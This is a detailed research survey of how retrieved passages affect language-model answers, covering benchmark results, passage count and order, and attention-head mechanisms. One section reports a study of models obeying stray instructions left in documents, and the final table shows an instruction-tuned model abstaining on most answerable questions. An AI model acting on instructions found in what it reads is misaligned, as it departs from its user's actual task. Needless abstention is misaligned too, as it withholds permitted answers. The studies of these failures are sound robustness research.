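Any passage at all seems to hurt the smallest models. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026), models with up to 3 billion parameters lost about as many known answers when given gold passages as when given poor ones. Telling a model that it may rely on its own knowledge, the kind of instruction that Shen and colleagues credit for their modest losses, made almost no difference. On 200 questions, Qwen2.5-3B scored 19.5% without retrieval, 12.0% when told to answer from the context and 12.5% when told to use the context only if it helped. Because the scoring used exact match, some of the answers counted as lost may have been correct but worded differently.

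A large model that hasn't been trained to follow instructions can also be fragile. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that documents without the answer cut the model's factual scores by 30–40% relative to no context. The prompt contained four worked examples, and in the version with documents, each example's documents supported its answer. The examples may have taught the model to trust the documents, an effect that Yoran and colleagues had seen in 2023. After training on questions with irrelevant documents, the drop in scores shrank to 10%.

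### Instructions left in the passages

Retrieved text can mislead a model even when it doesn't suggest an answer. Web pages and company files contain editing notes, interface labels and forwarded requests that look like instructions, such as "Output as JSON". *The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models ignore such text in simulated cases where it is left over from ordinary work on a document, not planted as an attack.

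Each test gives the model one real task, such as translating or summarising a text, and hides three stray instructions in the text. A model passes only if it does the task, ignores all three and gets the format right. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the tests, and GPT-4o judged the answers.

Among Qwen3 models with reasoning switched off, the pass rate fell from 66.0% for the version with 0.6 billion parameters to 37.6% for the one with 235 billion. Su and colleagues suggest that larger models overinterpret a document by separating the comments from the main text and then acting on the comments. Small models, they suggest, tend to process it all as one block of text.

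Reasoning made the dense Qwen3 models, which use all their weights for every token and have up to about 32 billion parameters, perform worse. It helped the three mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token and have between 30 and 235 billion parameters in total. Su and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of this design from the effect of size. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro generally did better than the open models, but neither was fully reliable.

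To look for a cause, they measured perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text likely and high when the text surprises it. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right)$$

For the smallest model, the average perplexity was 11.96 for bad answers, which obeyed the stray instructions, and 5.33 for good answers, which ignored them, a ratio of 2.24. For the 32B model, the averages were 3.69 and 2.85, a ratio of about 1.3, so the larger model gave the two kinds of answer more similar likelihoods.

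The bad answers all came from Qwen3-235B, which weakens this measurement. Larger models in the same family probably write more like it, so they would assign its answers higher probability whether or not they obeyed anything. The falling pass rates don't depend on this comparison.

The test measures something different from Capability II, since a stray instruction doesn't compete with the model's own knowledge of an answer. A model could have a D as high as its N and still switch to JSON because a web page contained an instruction to do so. Training can reduce this habit. Su and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 2,000 such examples by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each criterion it met. Its pass rate rose from 54.0% to 66.0% when the task and the text came in one message, and from 60.0% to 75.5% when the task was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions. Its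 scores on two general tests of instruction-following stayed about the same.

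## Results with real search results, in open and closed models

A typical system gives the model five or more passages at once. Some contain the answer, and others are on topic but don't. Models look more robust when tested on such mixtures than when given one passage chosen to mislead them.

### Eleven models on 1,500 questions

Cao and colleagues ran one of the broadest tests of this kind. The first version of their study, from May 2025, covered eleven models, and a later revision added the three-judge panel and the tests with reasoning switched off. They took 500 questions from each of Natural Questions, HotpotQA and ASQA, a dataset whose answers combine information from several sources. They split the 6 million articles in a June 2024 copy of Wikipedia into 20 million paragraphs, which they searched with BM25 and with BGE, a strong dense retriever.

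For each question, the model received the top 5, 10, 25, 50, 75 or 100 passages, arranged best first, best last (closest to the question) or in random order. Each model answered every question 36 times with retrieval and once without. Llama-3.3-70B marked the answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 93% of a sample of 2,000.

| Family | Models | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters | Open |
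| Mistral | Nemo (12 billion), Large (123 billion) | Open |
| Command | R (32 billion), R+ (104 billion) | Open |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, o3-mini | Closed |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Closed |

All eleven models scored above 80% on the no-degradation rate, retrieval size robustness and retrieval order robustness. GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 90%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered about as many questions correctly as those two but was less consistent, so Cao and colleagues would choose the OpenAI models over it.

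Larger models answered more questions correctly, but they were not reliably more robust. Llama-3.1-8B had a higher combined robustness score than the 70B version, mainly because its no-degradation rate was higher. A model that answers fewer questions correctly without retrieval has fewer correct answers to lose when retrieval is added, so the comparison does not show that the 8B model is better at ignoring bad passages. Cao and colleagues still advise extra care when adding retrieval to a model that already answers many questions correctly without it.

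### Right answers lost behind a good score

Mistral Large's results show that a model can score above 80% and still lose many correct answers to retrieval. Without retrieval, it answered more questions correctly than o3-mini. With retrieval, it answered fewer correctly than o3-mini, and fewer than it had without retrieval. It got about 14% of the questions right without retrieval but wrong with it. For a model that answers 65% of questions correctly without retrieval, that would be more than a fifth of its correct answers.

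Cao and colleagues also calculated what each model would score if it always kept the better of its answers with and without retrieval. Mistral Large and o3-mini would each gain about 12 points, and Mistral Large would overtake o3-mini, though no real system could achieve the full gain.

They repeated the exercise with passage counts and orders, picking the best answer from all the counts up to a given size or from all three orders. The gains were again large. They conclude that each question has its own best order, but the calculation can't establish that, because choosing the best of three attempts raises a score even when the attempts differ only by chance. Testing the claim would require a comparison with repeated runs in the same order.

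The paper concludes that, except in high-stakes uses, most system builders can use retrieval without worrying much about whether it helps, how many passages to include or how to order them. The averages support this for most of the eleven models, but not for Mistral Large, which would have done better without search.

### Showing the model its own draft

Cao and colleagues tried two other prompts that each take two calls to the model. Showing the model its own draft answer along with the passages consistently improved robustness, but having it pick out the relevant passages first did not.

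They suggest that the draft acts as an anchor. The draft is the same whatever the number or order of the passages, so the final answer varies less. It also gives the model a reason to keep a right answer when a passage contains a wrong one. But a model that stays close to its drafts will also keep some wrong answers that the passages would have corrected. The earlier ten-question example, with an invented result added for the draft prompt, shows how robustness can rise while accuracy falls.

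| Prompt | Right answers kept | Right answers lost | Wrong answers repaired | Total right | No-degradation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages only | 4 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 80% |
| Passages and draft | 5 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 90% |

With real search results, each model's best score across passage counts tended to be lower with the draft. The method therefore probably suits a knowledgeable model paired with an unreliable search. It makes little sense for private documents, where the draft would usually be a guess.

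### How many passages to include

For most of the eleven models, accuracy kept rising as the number of passages grew, and Cao and colleagues suggest adding as many as the budget allows. But *On the Influence of Context Size and Model Choice in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Vladika and Matthes, 2025) reports steady improvement up to about 15 snippets, then stagnation or decline. *RAGGED* (2025) compared many pairings of retriever and model and found that some models improve with more passages while others get worse, depending mainly on how well they handle noise.

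The content of the extra passages also matters. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, measured the relevance and distracting effect of passages from several retrievers on 1,500 questions. The chance of having at least one relevant passage levelled off quickly, especially with a reranker, so passages beyond about the tenth were mostly irrelevant. But passages far down the list had a distracting effect close to zero. The most misleading passages ranked near the top, and with dense retrievers, more than 60% of questions had at least one passage in the first ten with a distracting effect above 0.8. A model that can cope with the first ten passages may therefore lose little from the next ninety, which would fit the results of Cao and colleagues.

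A small study by Muthyam (2026), *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, appears to show the opposite. Muthyam asked 500 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs and varied the number of passages from two to five. The F1 score in the table measures word overlap with the reference answer and, unlike word recall, penalises extra words.

| Passages | Right paragraph retrieved | Answer in the model's input | F1 | Average input tokens |
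|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.6% | 69.9% | 0.510 | 242 |
| 3 | 77.8% | 74.9% | 0.540 | 341 |
| 4 | 80.7% | 77.8% | 0.474 | 425 |
| 5 | 83.4% | 79.6% | 0.426 | 470 |

The search improved at every step, but the answers got worse after three passages. Muthyam suggests that the longer input may have diluted the model's attention, but also mentions truncation, which seems the likelier cause. The model was FLAN-T5-base, a small model from 2022, and the software cut off its input at 512 tokens. Because the prompt put the question after the passages, cutting off a long input could have removed the question. The individual results also vary in ways that distraction wouldn't explain. For example, with passages of 140 tokens, F1 rose from 0.322 with four passages to 0.524 with five. The study is a good reason to check input lengths, but weak evidence about how current models handle extra passages.

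Giving the model fewer passages can also lower its score. In *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Iratni, Boughanem and Dkaki (2025) first tested MuSiQue questions with hand-picked contexts, and a single distracting passage cut the score on two-fact questions by more than 26%. They then trained a classifier to predict how many passages each question needs, so that they could retrieve only that many. With real searches, this method did worse on MuSiQue than always retrieving five passages.

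Even a perfect classifier would not have helped there. With a dense retriever, taking exactly the right number of passages gave an F1 of 0.200, compared with 0.221 for always taking five. The shorter list contained fewer distracting passages, but it also left out gold passages ranked third, fourth or fifth. On MultihopRAG, another multi-fact set, the classifier raised F1 from 0.612 to 0.642 with the same retriever. The model tested, Flan-T5-XL, was also old.

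### Whether the order matters

In hand-built contexts, the order of passages has a clear effect. Cuconasu and colleagues placed one relevant passage among four weakly distracting ones, and Qwen-2.5-7B answered 82.7% of questions correctly when the relevant passage came last and 79.0% when it came second. In a list of ten, a highly distracting passage misled the model more often at the beginning or end than in the middle.

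They then gave four models the top five reranked results from a real search. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three orders.

| Order | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best first | 65.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 | 74.3 |
| Best last | 68.0 | 71.3 | 69.6 | 74.4 |
| Shuffled | 66.7 | 71.0 | 69.9 | 74.6 |

They also tried two orders based on their measurements. One put the highest-ranked passages where the model made best use of relevant text, and the other put them where distracting text did least damage. Neither was significantly better than shuffling. They explain that a retriever's top results include both the relevant passages and the most misleading ones, so a favourable position helps both. The choice of retriever mattered far more. Qwen-2.5-7B answered about 51% of questions correctly with BM25 and 67–69% with BGE, whatever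 the order.

Cao and colleagues likewise found similar accuracy across passage orders. GPT-4o and o3-mini were most accurate with the best passage first, and the other models with it last. For most of these models, a builder who doesn't want to test orders could reasonably put the best passage next to the question, but the gain would be small.

Individual answers can change even when averages are similar. In *Stable-RAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the gold passage first in a list of five and rearranged the other four, and the models' answers still varied substantially.

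Some of the disagreement between studies may come from their choice of questions. In *Lost in the Evidence?*, Gabín, Perez and Parapar (2026) repeated earlier experiments on order and context size with newer models and found that a small set of questions can hide or exaggerate an effect of order. They describe how to work out how many questions give a stable result. They also re-examined a recent industry study and traced discrepancies to its limited range of questions and reliance on model judges. With real retrievers, the effects of order and context size depended strongly on the quality of the search and on the model. Cao and colleagues and Cuconasu and colleagues both used a model judge and 500 questions per set, so the three-point gap between Qwen's first two orders could easily disappear with other questions.

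### Adding irrelevant documents to a real search

In *URAG*, Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B multiple-choice questions with ten retrieved documents, then added ten more chosen at random from the collection as noise. The table gives accuracy for plain retrieval, the simplest of the eight methods they compared.

| Task | No retrieval | Ten retrieved | Ten retrieved and ten random |
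|---|---|---|---|
| Completing Python code (ODEX) | 88% | 86% | 85% |
| Choosing the message that describes a code change (LCA) | 21% | 76% | 22% |
| Checking claims made in conversations (DialFact) | 47% | 72% | 47% |

They conclude that retrieval is less sensitive to irrelevant text when the model already knows the subject well. The Python result is consistent with this, but retrieval hadn't improved the score on that task, so the random documents had no gain to erase. On the other two tasks, the scores fell back almost exactly to their level without retrieval.

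That is a surprisingly large loss for random text. When Mazuryk and colleagues added fourteen random passages to a gold one, no model lost more than 2.5 points under ordinary conditions. The extra documents may have pushed the useful ones out of the input. Nguyen and colleagues cut the retrieved text off at 4,000 tokens for at least one of the eight methods, and many of the documents were long. If that happened more widely, the model never saw the useful text, and the result is weak evidence about distraction.

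Their breakdown by what the model already knew is more informative. They split the questions into those the model answered correctly without retrieval and those it got wrong, then gave it the ordinary search results for both groups.

| Task | Right answers lost | Wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Python code (ODEX) | 4% | 14% |
| General questions (CRAG) | 18% | 50% |
| Conversational claims (DialFact) | 13% | 59% |
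| Health claims (HealthVer) | 12% | 27% |

Even where retrieval clearly raised the average score, the model got wrong roughly an eighth to a sixth of the questions it had answered correctly without retrieval. It had only a few options to choose from, so some of those correct answers were lucky guesses and the true losses are probably smaller.

Nguyen and colleagues also raised the number of retrieved documents from 10 to 500. On general questions, this barely changed the results of two methods built on the same model. On mathematics problems, it lowered the accuracy of HyDE, which searches with a hypothetical answer that the model writes, from 40% to 24%. Without retrieval, the model scored 34%. The researchers attribute the decline to longer lists containing more text that resembles the invented answer.

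### Why hand-picked passages look worse

Real searches also return highly distracting passages, so constructed tests are not necessarily unrealistic. Real search results seem less harmful mainly because they usually include a relevant passage as well. The no-degradation rate also overstates the robustness of models that know little, and most tests retrieve from Wikipedia, which contains few outright falsehoods.

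Both kinds of result can be right, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 questions unaided, and the retriever succeeds on 75% of the questions the model can answer and 75% of those it can't. Suppose also that the model loses 5% of the answers it knows when the search succeeds and 30% when it fails.

$$60 \times (0.75 \times 0.05 + 0.25 \times 0.30) = 6.75$$

The model loses about 7 answers out of 100, so its no-degradation rate is 93%. In a test that used only distracting passages, it would lose 30% of what it knows. A builder needs the 7% figure to predict average performance and the 30% figure to predict performance on subjects that the collection covers badly.

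*RAGFlip* contains a real case of the same contrast. When a replacement retriever missed a relevant passage that BM25 had found, the model's answer got worse on only 15–21% of the questions, largely because most of its answers had already been wrong. Across three replacement retrievers, the model had answered correctly in 79 of these cases, and it answered 76 of them wrongly after the change. The figures don't show whether the new passages misled the model or it had never known the answers.

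A tester can also combine the two approaches by corrupting the document collection and leaving the search unchanged. *RAGStress* (2026), which is unrelated to Zhou and colleagues' *RAG-Stress*, applies four kinds of corruption at three levels of severity and gives models the top five results. The prompt includes no instruction to distrust the passages, so the test measures each model's default behaviour. It is useful to builders who worry that their documents will become outdated or contaminated, a risk that Wikipedia-based tests barely cover.

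### Newer closed models

There also seems to be no published test like Cao and colleagues' for the newest closed models, and the closest evidence comes from narrower tasks. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in LLMs for Mental Health* (2026) compared six closed models with and without retrieval on a mental-health classification task. Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 76.1% to 82.6% with retrieval, and the weakest models gained the most. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mini did not change significantly. Stronger models may gain less because they already know most of what the search returns, but an unchanged average could also mean that retrieval corrected as many answers as it made wrong.

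GPT-6 Astra and the Claude models lost little in *VELD-QA* when the search found every gold page, so a better retriever would help them most. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, 83–88% of the total shortfall came from errors made when every gold page was present. The shortfall disappeared on questions about a single-page chart, for which the models received the same page in both conditions. This suggests that the extra pages caused the shortfall, rather than the prompt or the image quality.

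For models that read well, finding all the evidence can be harder than reading it. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) describes searches for a few relevant lines in long texts. In a text of a million characters with two such lines, the retriever had to return 920 lines, about 217,000 characters, before the results were sure to include both. In such a case, the top ten or even the top hundred results would miss part of the evidence, and the model could not make up for this by ignoring irrelevant lines.

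## How a model ignores a passage inside the network, and why it can fail

Comparing a model's answers with and without passages shows how often passages do harm, but not how they do it. When a model's weights are public, researchers can change one part of the network at a time and see whether the answer recovers. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja and colleagues did this mainly with unrelated text, which should be the easiest kind to ignore.

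### From a prompt to the next word

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token's position, the model keeps an internal state, a list of up to several thousand numbers. Every layer adds to this state through feed-forward blocks and attention heads. Feed-forward blocks work on one position at a time and supply much of the model's stored knowledge about a word, while attention heads move information from one position to another. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads.

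A head gives each position it can see a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Its output at the last position is

$$o = \sum_p \alpha_p v_p$$

where $\alpha_p$ is the weight on position $p$ and $v_p$ is the information that the head takes from there. Because the weights have a fixed total, attention to a passage leaves less for the question.

The model predicts the next token from the state at the last position. It turns that state into a logit, or raw score, for every token in its vocabulary, and then turns the logits into probabilities. If $\ell_t$ is the logit of token $t$, its probability is

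$$P(t) = \frac{e^{\ell_t}}{\sum_w e^{\ell_w}}$$

Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If the logit for "Berlin" falls by 2.3 and the others stay the same, the odds of "Berlin" against any other token fall about tenfold. If every logit falls by 2.3, the probabilities don't change.

### "The capital of Germany is"

Kukreja and colleagues gave a model the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is" and put another sentence in front of it. The table shows how much the logit for "Berlin" changed.

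| Kind of text | Text placed in front | Change in "Berlin" logit |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| Related | The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Random word | Calculator. | −0.2 |
| Irrelevant, short | Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Irrelevant, longer | Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| Counterfactual | The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

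The irrelevant sentences don't suggest another capital, so it is puzzling that the longer one lowered the score for "Berlin" almost as much as a false statement did.

This is a single example, and the averages over many facts are less clear-cut. The study used five base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. Four have about 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the fifth, GPT-2 XL, is smaller and older. In the next table, the margin is the gap between the logits of the correct answer and its strongest rival. The short text is an unrelated fact, and the long text is an unrelated Wikipedia paragraph of about 100 tokens.

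| Model | Gold text: logit | Short irrelevant: logit | Short irrelevant: margin | Long irrelevant: logit | Long irrelevant: margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.77 | −1.45 | −0.28 | −1.88 | −1.20 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.50 | −0.71 | −0.11 | −1.57 | −0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.96 | +0.52 | +0.33 | −0.48 | −0.79 |
| Pythia-6.9B | +0.69 | −0.53 | −0.53 | −1.23 | −0.90 |
| GPT-2 XL | +0.68 | −0.38 | −0.32 | −1.72 | −1.26 |

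The short text lowered the correct answer's logit by 1.45 in Llama, but the logits of competing answers also fell, so the correct answer's margin over them barely changed. The short text even helped Qwen. The long paragraph reduced the margin in all five models.

### Tracing the damage

As the model processes the word "Germany", its feed-forward blocks add related information to the state at that position. Putting an irrelevant sentence first left this information effectively unchanged. The blocks also add related information at the word "Computers", so the network holds information about both.

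Some heads then copy words from the irrelevant sentence to the last position, which the researchers call parroting. When the researchers swapped one word in the earlier text while keeping the heads' attention weights fixed, the heads' output shifted towards the new word. Parroting differs from induction, in which a head finds an earlier copy of the current word and repeats whatever followed it. When the researchers removed the earlier copy, the parroting heads kept 7–26% of their copying effect, while the induction heads kept almost none.

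Other heads, in the middle layers, are much more selective. The researchers picked the ten heads in each model that attended most to the answer in a gold sentence. These heads gave 19–27% of their attention to a correct answer in a matching sentence and only about 1% to unrelated text. But they also attended strongly to wrong answers of the right type, such as "Madrid", even when the sentence wasn't about capitals. This could help explain why on-topic passages mislead more than unrelated ones.

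Since these heads mostly avoid irrelevant text, the harm must arise in some other way. The researchers replaced the output of all middle-layer heads at the last position with their output from a run without the irrelevant text. In four of the five models, this recovered 41–90% of the drop in the correct answer's logit. In Qwen, it recovered nothing when the irrelevant text was the long paragraph. Preventing the same heads from attending to the irrelevant text raised the logit by at most 0.17, so most of the damage did not come from these heads attending directly to that text. Replacing their output also removed 33–87% of the benefit of a gold sentence, so it is not a useful defence.

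The researchers then looked for individual heads that attend to irrelevant text while contributing less to the correct answer. They call these intrusion heads, and most are in the last third of the network. An irrelevant sentence drew an extra 9–25% of these heads' attention on average, and their output contained more of the sentence's words.

The heads' support for "Berlin" also fell. The loss came from the parts of their output that they did not take from the irrelevant sentence, especially what they took from the question and the last position. The part that came from the irrelevant sentence had almost no effect on the correct answer, so the word "Computers" does not count against "Berlin". The loss ranged from about 0.06 in Llama to 2.95 in GPT-2 XL. The researchers chose the heads because their support fell, so the fall is not a separate finding, but the increase in copied words is,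 because it played no part in the selection.

### Masking ten heads, and replacing the internal state

If intrusion heads do harm by attending to the context, a simple remedy is to stop them from seeing it. A mask sets their attention to the context to zero, and their remaining weights rise so that they still add up to 1. Let $P$ be the part of a head's output that comes from the context, $U$ the rest, and $a$ the share of attention that went to the context. The mask changes the output from $P + U$ to

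$$\frac{U}{1-a}$$

If a quarter of the head's attention went to the context, the mask removes the copied words and makes the question's contribution a third stronger. Both changes can help, but the researchers found that their relative importance varied between models.

They chose about ten heads per model using simple factual questions, leaving out heads that the model uses to read gold passages. They then masked the same heads on four other tasks: two sets of school mathematics problems with irrelevant statements, HotpotQA with extra paragraphs, and the medical question set PubMedQA with extra research abstracts. On average, this recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to the extra text. Eight extra paragraphs cut Llama's accuracy on HotpotQA from 68% to 18%, and masking raised it to 47%. Masking the twenty highest-scoring heads, including some that help with gold passages, recovered only 30.5%.

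The results behind the 57% average are uneven. With four extra HotpotQA paragraphs instead of eight, the mask changed accuracy by between −4 and +4 points. The researchers give two figures for PubMedQA, 63.3% and 45.3%, and using the lower one would reduce the overall average to about 52%.

In a second experiment, they replaced the entire internal state at the last position with the state from a run without the distracting text, and repeated this for every token the model generated. This recovered 97.6% of the lost accuracy on average.

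| Intervention | Accuracy recovered | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Mask about ten heads' view of the context | 57% | Access to the network, heads chosen for that model, and the position of the context |
| Replace the last position's state | 97.6% | Access to the network and a second run without the distracting text |

The 97.6% figure shows that the damage passes through the last position, but it is weak evidence of where the damage began. In Llama, Mistral and Pythia, the researchers replaced the state when only two of the 32 layers were left to run. By then, the state from the clean run probably already contained most of the right answer. An experiment on the layers is more informative. Replacing the output of the first third of the layers at the last position recovered at most 12% of the lost logit in the four models other than Qwen, while replacing the output of the middle third recovered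 56–74%.

Replacing the state is not a practical defence, because it requires knowing which text is useless, and anyone who knows that could delete the text instead. The mask works without this knowledge, but it doesn't distinguish useful passages from useless ones. When the context contained both a gold sentence and an irrelevant one, hiding the whole context from twenty heads made the right answer less likely in Llama, Mistral and Qwen. The HotpotQA results are more encouraging on this point, since those contexts always included the supporting passages.

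### Words that gain probability just by appearing

A model can copy a word from its prompt even when the prompt contains no misleading statement. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Llama See, Llama Do* that models give a higher probability to any token that has already appeared in the prompt, an effect they call contextual entrainment. Putting "Japan is in Asia" before "Greece is located on the continent of" makes "Asia" more likely, and so does the single word "Asia". Even a random word, such as "Promotion" before a question about the colour of mangoes, becomes a more likely answer. These words usually start with a probability between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000, and appearing in the context can multiply that probability by 10 to 100.

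The effect was stronger for false statements than for true ones. It occurred in all five models tested, which had up to 13 billion parameters and included one tuned to follow instructions. Related text could also help by making the question clearer. For example, Llama-3.1-8B continued "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words like "love" and "football", but answered "Spanish" when given a sentence about Russia's language.

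Niu and colleagues then trained a switch for each head in Llama-3.1-8B, rewarding a larger lead for the right answer over the distracting one and penalising the number of heads turned off. For questions about capital cities, this method selected 36 heads. The context had raised the distracting word's average rank among the model's possible next tokens from about 1,757th to 38th, and turning off the 36 heads lowered it to 1,290th. The right answer ranked first throughout, so the copying didn't change the answer for well-known capitals. Copying is more likely to change the answer when the model is less sure.

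None of these 36 heads is among the twenty strongest intrusion heads that Kukreja and colleagues found in the same model. Two unrelated lists of these sizes would share fewer than one head on average, so finding no overlap is unsurprising. It does suggest that copying words and losing support for the right answer involve largely different heads.

Researchers disagree about whether the same heads cause entrainment for every kind of question. Niu and colleagues found a different set of 30 to 110 heads for each type of fact and concluded that the heads are specific to the task. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, repeated the search in the same model for 19 types of relationship and found many of the same heads repeatedly. They turned heads off and measured how much of the right answer's lost lead over the distracting answer came back, where 1 means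 all of it. Eighty heads chosen from a mixture of relationships scored 1.46, compared with 1.40 for 80 chosen for the exact relationship. Heads that rarely appeared in the searches scored only 0.08.

So there does seem to be a common set of heads, along with some that matter only for particular relationships. The scores above 1 mean that turning off the heads increased the right answer's lead beyond what it had been with no context, so the heads may have effects beyond the distraction.

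In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) found the same effect for whole sentences. The table shows the percentage of factual questions that three base models and their instruction-tuned versions answered correctly. The true statement is about a different subject from the question. Before a question about Tokyo, for example, the true statement could be "Paris is part of France" and the false one "Tokyo is part of France".

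| Model | No context | True statement | False statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 57.0 | 7.6 | 29.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, tuned | 80.8 | 74.3 | 69.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 79.4 | 44.7 | 22.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned | 79.2 | 73.0 | 55.3 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 67.4 | 54.4 | 38.1 |
| Mistral-7B, tuned | 80.8 | 81.4 | 64.6 |

Instruction tuning removed most of the harm from true but irrelevant statements and less of the harm from false ones. A base model continues text, so some of its errors may come from repeating the pattern of the first sentence without treating the second as a question. Results from base models, including most of those in *The Intrusion Pathway*, may therefore overstate how easily irrelevant text disrupts a chat model.

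Liu and Chu also found that turning off a shared set of heads, 2–4% of the total, cut entrainment roughly in half. This raised average accuracy from 60.7% to 64.5% when the prompt included a true but irrelevant statement. It also lowered accuracy by 2.3 points when there was no context, with most of the loss in the base models.

### Whether size helps

Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (*Better and Worse with Scale*, 2026) measured entrainment in base models with between 111 million and 13 billion parameters. As the models grew, the amount by which a false statement boosted its wrong answer fell from 9.69 logits to 2.30, while the amount by which a random word boosted itself rose from 0.82 to 1.97. They suggest that larger models are better both at copying patterns and at rejecting statements that contradict what they know, and that only the copying applies to a random word.

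Liu and Chu tested newer families with up to 72 billion parameters and found a different trend for false statements. As model size increased, false sentences entrained the models slightly more and true sentences entrained them less. In *MisleadQA*, counterfactual passages also misled the 32B version of Qwen3 more often than the 8B version. The two entrainment studies measured different things, since one used single words and the other whole sentences, but together they make it unsafe to assume that larger models resist false passages better.

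### Copying from the passage or recalling from memory

A model also needs heads that find useful information. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) describes retrieval heads, a small set that locates the requested information in a long input and carries it to the output. These heads were present in all four model families it examined, and according to *DySCO* (2026), they typically make up less than 5% of all heads. *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (2025) identifies another group, contextual heads, which control the model's overall attention to its input. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, only five of the top twenty contextual heads were also among the top twenty retrieval heads.

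At least in some models, useful and harmful heads are distinct enough to mask separately. In each of five models, Kukreja and colleagues found that three to six of the top twenty intrusion heads were also among the top twenty retrieval heads, the ones that read gold sentences. When they excluded these shared heads, hiding a gold sentence from Llama's retrieval heads lowered the right answer's logit by 0.49, while hiding it from the intrusion heads lowered it by 0.06. But in Pythia, masking the intrusion heads did slightly more harm than masking the retrieval heads. These labels describe how a head scored on one test, and a single head can have several functions.

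When a passage contradicts what the model has memorised, some attention heads push the output towards the passage's answer and others towards the memorised one. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) found heads that did this consistently in three small models, by measuring how much each head favoured the capital city in the prompt over the memorised one. The choice probably depends on more than one component, since the final logits add up contributions from many heads and feed-forward blocks.

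Researchers can also push a model towards the passage or towards its own knowledge by adding a vector to its internal state. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) found that it was easier to make a model copy from the passage than recall its own knowledge. At best, pushing models towards recall recovered the remembered answer in 43–70% of cases, depending on the model and the question set. This is a problem for Capability II, which requires recall when the passage is useless.

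### Reading relevance from the internal state

A network may hold information about whether a passage is useful even when its answer does not reflect that information. Researchers test for this with a probe, a simple classifier that takes the network's internal state as input.

Huq, Child and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Before Answering*, used 2,391 questions, with names replaced so that models couldn't answer from memory. For each question they built three contexts of five documents: one with a gold document, one with none, and one with a gold document and an altered copy giving a different answer. A probe classified each context as sufficient, insufficient or contradictory, using one layer's state at the last position of the prompt. Across 16 models with up to 32 billion parameters, it was right 69–91% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. A classifier that used only the words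 of the question and documents was right 36% of the time, so obvious differences in wording can't explain the result.

Most models did little better than chance when the researchers asked for the same judgement in the prompt. Qwen3.5-9B reached at most 34%, while its probe reached 91%. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, which searched the output for particular refusal or conflict phrases and could miss a judgement phrased differently. The gap was smaller for some models that follow instructions well. The best prompt reached 80% with Qwen3-4B, against 89% for the probe, and the two tied at 82% with gpt-oss-20b, the only reasoning model in the study.

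*LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal* (2026) also found that a probe could read relevance from models' internal states. This signal was related to the judgements the models wrote but did not always match them. Similarly, models in *MisleadQA* sometimes recognised that a passage did not apply and still used its answer.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Huq and colleagues tested whether the model uses it by replacing the state for one question with the state for another that had a different kind of context. The output of a probe later in the network usually changed to match the replacement. The replacement also influenced the generated text but did not fully determine it. The probes became less accurate as contexts grew longer, especially a probe trained on five documents.

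*How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (Yeh and Li, 2026) examined three larger models, Gemma3-27B, Llama4-17B and Qwen3-Next-80B. Yeh and Li reduced the internal states at the last position to two dimensions and plotted them. In Llama 4, the states for random passages separated from the rest by about layer 23, but those for relevant and distracting passages stayed mixed until about layer 35 and never separated completely. Probes can still be highly accurate despite this overlap, since they can use all the dimensions and learn from labelled examples. The distracting documents that Huq's team used may also have been easier to recognise, because they came from a small collection built for other questions.

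The same study found a drawback to instruction tuning. The table gives the percentage of each kind of response when Gemma3-27B was given one passage in its context along with a trivia question it could answer without passages.

| Version | Passage | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Distracting | 79.5 | 15.8 | 4.7 |
| Base | Random | 89.4 | 6.8 | 3.8 |
| Instruction-tuned | Distracting | 8.5 | 29.7 | 61.8 |
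| Instruction-tuned | Random | 1.7 | 0.7 | 97.6 |

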